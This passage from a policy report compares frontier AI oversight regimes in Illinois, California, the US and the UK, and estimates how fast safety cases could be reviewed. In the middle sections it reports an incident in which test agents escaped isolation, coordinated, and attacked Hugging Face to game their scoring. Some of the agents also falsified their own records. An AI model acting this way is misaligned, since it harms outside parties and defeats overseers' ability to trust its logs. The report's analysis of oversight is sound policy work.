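Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a published framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. From then on, each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

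The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

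Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers compliance with the act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance only with the section on frontier AI frameworks, and quotes part of the statute. On this narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check duties elsewhere in the act, such as reporting safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

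On either reading, the auditor judges compliance, not whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until outsiders have spent a month attacking the safeguards. The developer stops the test after ten days and releases the model on 1 March 2028. The auditor reports the deviation on 1 December, and the developer publishes the redacted report on 31 December, when the model has been available for ten months.

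The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million for a later one. The audit rule covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue, or at most 0.01% if that revenue is $10 billion. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from a customer might cost more.

If the developer had never promised a month of attacks in its framework, the same release might not have deviated from it. The auditor could then report substantial compliance even though the model was just as dangerous. A developer also has some reason to promise less, since each specific promise gives the auditor something to check. The act limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the measures that reduce the risk, but the developer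 chooses the thresholds.

The Illinois audit is therefore an opinion about a company's conduct that others rely on. The attorney general can use it to decide whether to sue, and customers or insurers can use the published version. A developer may release a model before the audit, and may keep offering it after an unfavourable one. The developer also hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but not one that hopes to be hired again next year.

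The bill only partly covers models that stay inside a company. Its engrossed text, an earlier version published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so using a model only internally would not trigger the report that accompanies a release. Catastrophic risk, however, includes risk from developing, storing and using a model. The engrossed text also counts certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. The state could therefore hear about an unreleased model after something had gone wrong.

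### California will certify verifiers but require no verification

California began by regulating the people who assess AI, before requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), after the state Senate approved the final version 39 to 0. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for AI auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the methods for doing so.

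By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for IVO applications, the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds for suspension it must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. If it redacts that report, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits.

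A second new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws resemble the European railway rules on who may act as an assessor, but the railway rules also specify when a company needs an assessment. SB 813 states that no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California. A developer that hires an IVO can release its model whatever the IVO concludes.

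The opinion could still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, and the developer could cite it as a sign that it took care. A judge or jury may still decide that the developer was careless, so this gives companies only a modest reason to hire an IVO.

Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for California's agency to have its criteria ready. Unless the agency finishes early, some developers will have to choose their first Illinois auditor before California has designated anyone. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both SB 813 and AB 1405.

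### Washington and London depend on cooperation

The US federal government has no equivalent of SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. It relies on Executive Order 14409 and a voluntary accord from September 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a general rule requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would ordinarily need an act of Congress. A developer can decline to join a voluntary accord or leave it. An unfavourable finding by government testers under such an arrangement is therefore advisory, though a company that depends on federal contracts might hesitate to ignore it.

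Britain is in a similar position. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science praised the AI Security Institute's work but observed that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

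Other British laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, may apply to particular uses of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described this body of law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It mainly covers harm to people's rights once organisations use AI on them, such as biased profiling of prisoners. A review before release might not catch such harm.

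### The Senate draft and the 45-day bill

Three US senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. They are John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that cites Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. As of 14 September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

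As reported, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The government would seem to have an objection power, since it would block particular models instead of approving every one. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

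Much would depend on whether a block on release stays in force while the company challenges it in court. Under Britain's offshore rules, a suspension stays in force during an appeal. If the same applied to an AI model, a year of litigation could outlast the model's commercial life, and the government would in effect win even if the court later ruled against it. But if the company could release the model in the meantime, a harmful model could do its damage before the judge ruled.

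The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit is due. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, so even people who dislike the power to block may support federal limits on the states.

A separate bill would have given the government access to models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. That would have given testers more time than the FDA has to review an application for a clinical trial. However, unless the government could object to the release at the end of that period, it could only give advice.

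### California's November 2026 recommendations

California's state government has proposed replacing its reliance on disclosure. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations for three main changes. First, the state would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Second, companies would need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Third, the state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

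The shutdown order would be an objection power, and the testing would at least produce a relied-on opinion. Whether the testing amounted to acceptance would depend on what the legislature writes, because the law would also have to bar developers from going ahead until they had passed. SB 813, signed ten weeks earlier, left the use of verifiers voluntary, so legislators would also have to depart from it.

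Testing during training would address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that most AI safety cases begin when a model is ready for release. The cap on self-improvement would go further and cover models that a company never intends to sell.

The governor's office linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents are a good reason to regulate testing and internal use, since a review only at release would have come too late. The proposals are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

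### Britain's proposed duty to prevent harm

*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no legal right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. The committee also found too little control over training and internal use, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, and no official definition of acceptable risk. The other gaps concern incident reports, liability and whistleblowers.

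The last of these has already caused trouble, since the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to invent their own threshold for severe harm. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It suggests that a combination of measures may be necessary, including targeted laws and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

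A British law on AI could fill those gaps without requiring a regulator to accept the safety case. It could work like COMAH, under which a chemical site can open without a favourable verdict. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Parliament could keep those models off the British market but could not stop their release elsewhere.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up some of these ideas on 30 November, when he proposed four principles: control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. The Labour MP Liam Byrne published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham said independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. His principle of control includes being able to intervene when AI goes wrong, which could support a power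 to stop a release.

Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given how much evidence Anthropic had recently redacted. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. He offered the principles as a starting point for discussion before Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

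### Rules and proposals compared

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Type of review | May a developer release against an unfavourable finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's assessment and registration | In force since August 2023 | Acceptance, mainly of a chatbot's answers | No, if it offers a covered service to the public in mainland China |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Objection power | Yes, until the Commission restricts the model |
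| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Relied-on opinion | Yes, if the developer still judges the risk acceptable and justifies this to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure; any outside evaluation is advice | Yes, within the limits of its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Relied-on opinion about compliance | Yes, though the state may seek penalties for violations |
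| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026; SB 813 criteria due by January 2028 | Relied-on opinion, if a developer chooses to get one | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409 and September 2026 accord | Executive order and voluntary agreement | Advice | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating without statutory powers | Advice | Yes |
| US Senate draft | Under negotiation; no text published by mid-September | Objection power | No, if the government blocks the release, subject to a court challenge |
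| US bill for 45 days' prior access | Blocked | Advice, unless combined with a power to object | Yes, if the bill gave access alone |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Relied-on opinion, with an emergency objection power | Undecided; the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Committee report | Undecided; the gaps listed include verification and a power to halt deployment | Undecided |

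## Could regulators review frontier AI safety cases fast enough?

A power to block a model is useful only if somebody can judge the developer's safety argument in time. That depends on how often developers have to submit cases, how long each one takes to review and how quickly the models change. Deciding how often to require a case is hard for AI because a model has no obvious start-up date like an oil platform's, and may be running commands on computers long before the public can use it.

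### What "before operation" could mean

Much of a frontier model's ability to carry out tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards success. The developer then tests the model, lets its own staff use it and offers it to the public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy. At any point the developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools.

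OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out precautions for three stages. During research OpenAI tries to contain the model, during internal deployment it tests the model and monitors its behaviour, and on public release it also guards against misuse. Its legal commitments start later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers.

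Changes after release can also trigger a review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. This resembles the offshore rule on material changes, which also relies on the operator to notice them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much earlier trigger, under which a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such a case is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

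The Chinese business journalist 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the documentation would cover how the company discourages bad behaviour during training, confines the model and monitors what it does. For example, OpenAI would look for training tasks that a model can pass by cheating and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

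OpenAI also set out how it would review these documents. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a "dissent report" that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company has a plan for pausing every affected run if a new security flaw undermines that argument. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

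Each leader's veto has the force of acceptance inside the company, but the operator is still accepting its own case. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times, gives a reason to worry about this. Two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Leaders may well use their vetoes more readily after such an episode, but they still work for a company that has release dates to meet.

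### The attack that happened during a test

The attack took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test involved tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research prototype, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes.

About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's premises to examine the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out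 how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

A regulator that reviewed models only at public release would have had no say over the prototype. The attack also came from a dangerous-capability test, and such tests provide much of the evidence for a release case. A developer cannot finish that case without running the model, so it first needs a smaller case that the testing itself is safe. Drug regulation similarly distinguishes between trials and sales.

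OpenAI's proposed trigger might not have caught this either if a regulator had copied it literally, because it applies to continuing a training run and the attack happened during an evaluation. A better trigger might be the first time a developer lets a new model act through tools on a large scale, whether to train, test or deploy it.

Other important decisions came before any release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists some that OpenAI's employees made: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when models coordinated to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. A regulator could hardly hold a 90-day assessment before each of these. After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI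 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

A regulator could instead tie reviews to what models can do. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI suggested that developers show they have adequate safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. Capability would be measured by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and by other tests. This could spare a regulator from reviewing minor releases. But OpenAI left the exact threshold open, and a new tool could make a model more dangerous without improving how well it predicts text.

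Releasing the weights should be a separate trigger for review because it is the one decision the developer cannot reverse. A safety case that relies on the developer monitoring users or being able to withdraw the model no longer works once other people have copies.

### How much work the cases would create

The number of safety cases depends on what counts as a major release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026 and then began preparing its Astra models. The company also seems to be speeding up. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly.

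Suppose that five developers each submit four cases a year, and that each case takes four person-months to review, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case did. Reviewing all 20 cases would take 80 person-months a year, or 6.7 full-time reviewers before allowing for holidays.

They would not be, because cases don't arrive at convenient intervals. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

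wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × mean review time

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewers are busy. If all seven work together on one case at a time, a review takes them about 17 days and they are busy 95% of the time. The first part of the formula comes to 20, so an average case waits 20 × 17 days, or more than 11 months, before its review starts. The wait is this long because a team with only 5% of its time free takes a very long time to clear the backlog when several cases arrive together.

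| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review | Average time from submission to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 11.4 months | 12 months |
| 8 | 83% | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 67% | 24 days | 1.2 months |
| 14 | 48% | 8 days | 17 days |

Hiring an eighth reviewer cuts the average time to a result from a year to three months. A finance ministry that funded only the seven reviewers who seemed to be needed would therefore save very little money and cause most of the delay.

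The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If every review took the same time, the average wait would halve. The wait would grow if developers released models in clusters, which is likely when they are competing. The figures also assume that ten people can finish a case in a tenth of the time one person would take. If the ten worked in five pairs instead, and each pair took two months per case, the average wait for a review to start would fall to about 12 days, but the result would arrive an average of 2.4 months after submission.

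Four person-months per case is also probably too little. DeepMind's reviewers mostly read published documents, ran no tests of their own and looked at a single risk. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 2.5 full-time staff 11 weeks, or more than six person-months, and covered only one question at one company. A full case would have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the company's security. At 12 person-months per case, the same 20 cases would need 20 reviewers, with no slack.

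Requiring safety cases at earlier stages and revisions after material changes would add to the review work. The next table keeps the figure of four person-months and assumes one extra case for the training run behind each release. It also adds 110 revisions, applying the Australian offshore rate of 5.5 revisions per new case to the 20 release cases only. Each revision is assumed to take a third as much work as a new case, in line with the 30 days NOPSEMA has for a revision and the 90 it has for a new case.

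| What the regulator reviews | Submissions a year | Person-months | Reviewers with no slack | Reviewers if busy two-thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each major release | 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Each release and its training run | 40 | 160 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Releases, training runs and revisions | 150 | 307 | 25.6 | 38 |

The figure in the last row could easily be too low, because AI developers may change their products more often than oil companies change their platforms. But a regulator of 38 people would still be small, so total headcount seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

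### Where the reviewers would come from

Money is not the main obstacle either, at least in Britain. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If a reviewer costs £200,000 a year including overheads, 38 reviewers would cost £7.6 million a year, and £120 million would pay for nearly 16 years of their work. But the government intends the money for testing, research and technical standards, so a duty to decide on safety cases would compete with those for funding.

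The other agencies are harder to compare because their jobs differ. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and their work covered much more than frontier models. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the federal government. At $300,000 a person, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

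Few people can do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness. That job is more senior, but the gap is still large. The institute can also lose staff to AI companies. Jasmine Wang led a team there before returning in 2025 to OpenAI, where she helped lead its safety case programme. OpenAI dismissed her and two colleagues in 2026, as the three recount in a letter to the company's oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

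Wang's move need not harm safety, since competent people have to write the cases. But an agency that trains reviewers and then loses them to developers will spend much of its time training replacements. Its staff may also be reluctant to offend a likely future employer.

Britain's AI Security Institute would face a further difficulty if it became a regulator, because it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. After Piper Alpha, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. A minister who wanted an AI company to invest in Britain might be unhappy if the department's own officials refused the company's safety case.

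Private auditors are also scarce. METR and a few other organisations already do work similar to the audits that the Illinois law calls for, so Bramwell (2026) exaggerates slightly in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* by describing the auditors as "a profession that does not exist". But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may make it measure a model late or skip a release. This single type of measurement takes much less work than reviewing a safety case.

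The same people also appear repeatedly in this field. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes helped to write METR's November 2026 study of AI capabilities a few weeks after reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. If a regulator hired even five such people, private evaluators would notice their absence. An Illinois auditor, the EU's AI Office and a new British regulator could all be trying to hire the same staff.

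### How quickly a case goes out of date

METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

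| Time since the developer submitted the case | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 5 years | about 100,000-fold | about 380-fold |

If the best model could manage 20-hour tasks when a 90-day review began, the best model at the end might manage tasks of about 35 hours. The five-year row covers nearly 17 doublings at the faster rate. It isn't a forecast, but it shows that Australia's five-yearly revision would be useless as the main safeguard for AI, as would an assessment that took as long as Britain's for a new reactor design.

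These measurements are uncertain. In January 2026 METR said the true horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could be as much as 2.3 times METR's central estimate, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. The title of the November study also warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a problem for a regulator that wants a numerical trigger.

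The growth figures describe the best model available at any given time, but a model under review may not change at all. If a developer freezes a model in March, it will not be 1.8 times as capable in June. A sound argument that it cannot help to build a biological weapon may well remain sound, though users might discover better prompts or connect it to better tools. The review mostly loses relevance in those 90 days, because the developer may already be using a stronger successor internally, and the regulator's most careful work will have gone into a model that customers are about to stop using.

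Competing models also reduce the value of a refusal. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a regulator spent a year deciding that a closed model was too good at hacking, people could probably download something similar before the decision arrived. A delay of a few months might still help if companies used it to repair their software. But a regulator that wanted a longer delay would have to control published weights too, including those from abroad.

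### Reducing the number of reviews

One remedy is to agree in advance on the changes a developer may make without a new review. The safety case would state the limits within which its argument holds, and the regulator would accept those limits along with the case. FDA already allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. Their makers can describe future changes in a plan and then make them without a separate application.

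For a frontier model, the limits might allow the developer to improve the model's writing and fix errors without revising the safety case. The developer would have to revise it if the model's score on a hacking test rose by more than a set amount, if the model gained access to a new type of tool, or if the developer removed a monitor. If such limits covered three-quarters of the 110 revisions in the workload estimate, total work would fall from 307 person-months to 197. Buhl and colleagues' sketch similarly includes a margin for a year of expected improvement, which the developer can use to decide when to write a new case.

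The developer would run most of the tests that show whether a model is still within its limits, so it could miss or ignore a dangerous change. Superficial similarity can be misleading, as with the replacement motor in the Australian crane accident. Similarly, two versions of a model can have the same hacking score but behave differently when a task turns out to be impossible.

Another remedy is to review what a developer's models have in common once a year instead of in every safety case. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned periodic assessments of the risk from each company as a whole rather than from a single model. A regulator could review security, monitoring and staff procedures this way, since they may change less often than the models do. If these took up half the work of reviewing each case, reviewing them once a year for each of five developers and the rest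 for each of 20 releases would take 50 person-months instead of 80. However, a mistake about a company's monitoring would then affect all its models, so the shared part would deserve more scrutiny than it gets in any single case today.

A regulator can also approve a rule, such as OpenAI's automatic pause, and let it operate without further decisions. The regulator could require every developer to have such a pause, check occasionally that it works and punish anyone who disables it. The pause would then take effect within minutes without lengthening the regulator's queue, but it wouldn't stop behaviour that the monitors don't detect.

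### Reviewers on site, and who pays for them

A reviewer who first sees a safety case on the day it is submitted spends weeks learning how the company works. A reviewer already based at the company can start reading while the developer is still writing. This does not reduce the total work much, but it allows a good part of it to be done before submission, as early talks with sponsors do for the FDA.

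The July investigation shows that fuller access can make a review slower but better informed. Wijk and colleagues initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a more complete set of transcripts. They spent six days there over nearly three weeks, and thought the broader data made their report much stronger.

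A permanent government reviewer could also see evidence that a company will not publish, such as the material behind METR's November findings that Anthropic redacted, but would depend on employees being willing to talk. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal has made former coworkers afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts in ways that OpenAI had previously encouraged. Legal protection for staff who speak to the regulator would therefore also save time.

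Working so closely with a company can soften a reviewer's judgement. Wijk and colleagues at METR write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back. It could still come to share the company's assumptions, so it would probably have to move its reviewers between developers every year or two.

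Fees could cover these costs, as levies do for NOPSEMA. Split among five developers, £7.6 million a year is about £1.5 million each, which is small for companies that can afford to train frontier models. Fees set by law would also let an agency pay more than ordinary civil service salaries without negotiating with the finance ministry every year. Experienced reviewers would still take time to find or train, and the agency would have to charge the same fee whether it accepted or refused a case.

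Computing may cost more than the reviewers do. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their short investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI provided free. At that rate, 40 full reviews a year would cost $16 million in computing. A regulator that accepted free computing from the companies it regulates would have a milder version of the Gujarat auditors' problem, so the law should either make access compulsory or include its cost in the fee.

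### Using AI to review AI

Having AI do part of the work would be the quickest way to shorten the queue. If it halved the effort for each case, seven reviewers would be busy only 48% of the time and the average wait would fall from more than 11 months to about eight days. AI is well suited to searching thousands of pages for contradictions, repeating calculations, checking that the cited tests exist and reading far more records of agents' behaviour than people can.

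Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had little choice but to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They describe these agents as "often-unreliable" and warn that their methods may have missed relevant activity. Using the agents was probably still better than having three people read a small sample by hand.

Models are weaker at judgment, the most important part of a review. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Reviewing a safety case differs from scoring philosophy, but it also requires judging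 arguments that have no checkable answer. For now, AI seems more likely to reduce the time reviewers spend reading than the time they spend judging. At the current rate of progress, this could change within the time it takes to pass a law.

An AI reviewer would also work from evidence that other AI systems may have altered. In the July incident, agents researched how to forge or delete their own records. They succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, for instance by making it appear that they had run a different command. A regulator would need records that the model under review cannot change, which OpenAI's guidelines call for.

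The choice of reviewing model can also create a conflict of interest, because the most capable one may come from the company whose case is under review or from its main competitor. A model from the same family as the one being assessed might miss the same problems as the safety case. A regulator could use models from several developers and plant known errors in some cases to see which models find them, but its staff would need time to run those checks and follow up false alarms.

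Developers can also use AI to write their safety cases. British offshore cases grew to 800 pages when people wrote them without AI, and an AI system can produce that much text in an afternoon. A regulator that used AI to read faster might receive longer documents, unless it limited their length and required a named person at the company to explain the argument without help.

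## What are the arguments for each arrangement in frontier AI?

Faster review would make any arrangement more attractive, but it would not settle who should judge a safety case or whether they should be able to stop a release. American think tanks, AI companies and members of Congress proposed competing answers in 2026. Most of these proposals combine elements of acceptance, opinion that others rely on, and advice.

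### Approval before release

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for the most capable AI models. A model that failed the review would stay off the market. Cars are a poor example, because American manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, but the other two fit.

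His best evidence is what happened without such a law. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review that gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But within two weeks, on 12 June, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, in effect worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed.

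Sexton writes that the government already has a standing veto, so he is not proposing to give it one. His proposal would keep the veto but add rules. Every developer would go through the same evaluation, the public would see as much of the reasoning as practicable, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first. He would also raise the budget of CAISI, the federal body that tests models, from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

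Some developers and legislators want the government to have a similar power. Anthropic proposed in June that the government test models much as the FAA tests aircraft, and block or reverse the deployment of those that fail, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

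Sexton concedes the two main objections, that an agency may be slow and that a president may abuse its power. His example of slowness is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. A delay that long could exceed the time an AI model stays in use.

### How well drug regulation fits AI

People often call for "an FDA for AI" without saying which part of FDA they mean. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the essential part as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

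They explain that the combination is powerful because the regulator usually has a higher standard than the company, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. A company with other products in development also has a reason to behave well, because it will need the same regulator's approval again. This incentive could be strong in AI, where a leading developer may release several models a year. The veto also helps the regulator set testing standards, because a company that wants approval has to produce results in a form the regulator will accept.

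But a drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients who took it can be pooled. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or builds new software around it, often after the developer has released it. It is hard to say when a changed model counts as a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and roughly estimate its probability. An AI regulator may be able to list some disasters but not estimate their probability, and may fail to imagine others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

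The regulator needs to see what companies are doing, too. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and large banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclose far less. Even drug companies do not always keep their promises after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

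Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should begin before a large training run, because a thief could copy and run an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf. Data centre owners could help detect unreported runs because large runs need so much computing power.

They do not conclude that approval is impossible. They suspect that it works best in an industry with few companies, and frontier AI already meets that condition fairly well because only a handful can afford to train frontier models. The weakest point is measurement, because the reliability of a veto depends on the tests behind it.

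### An evaluation that cannot block a release

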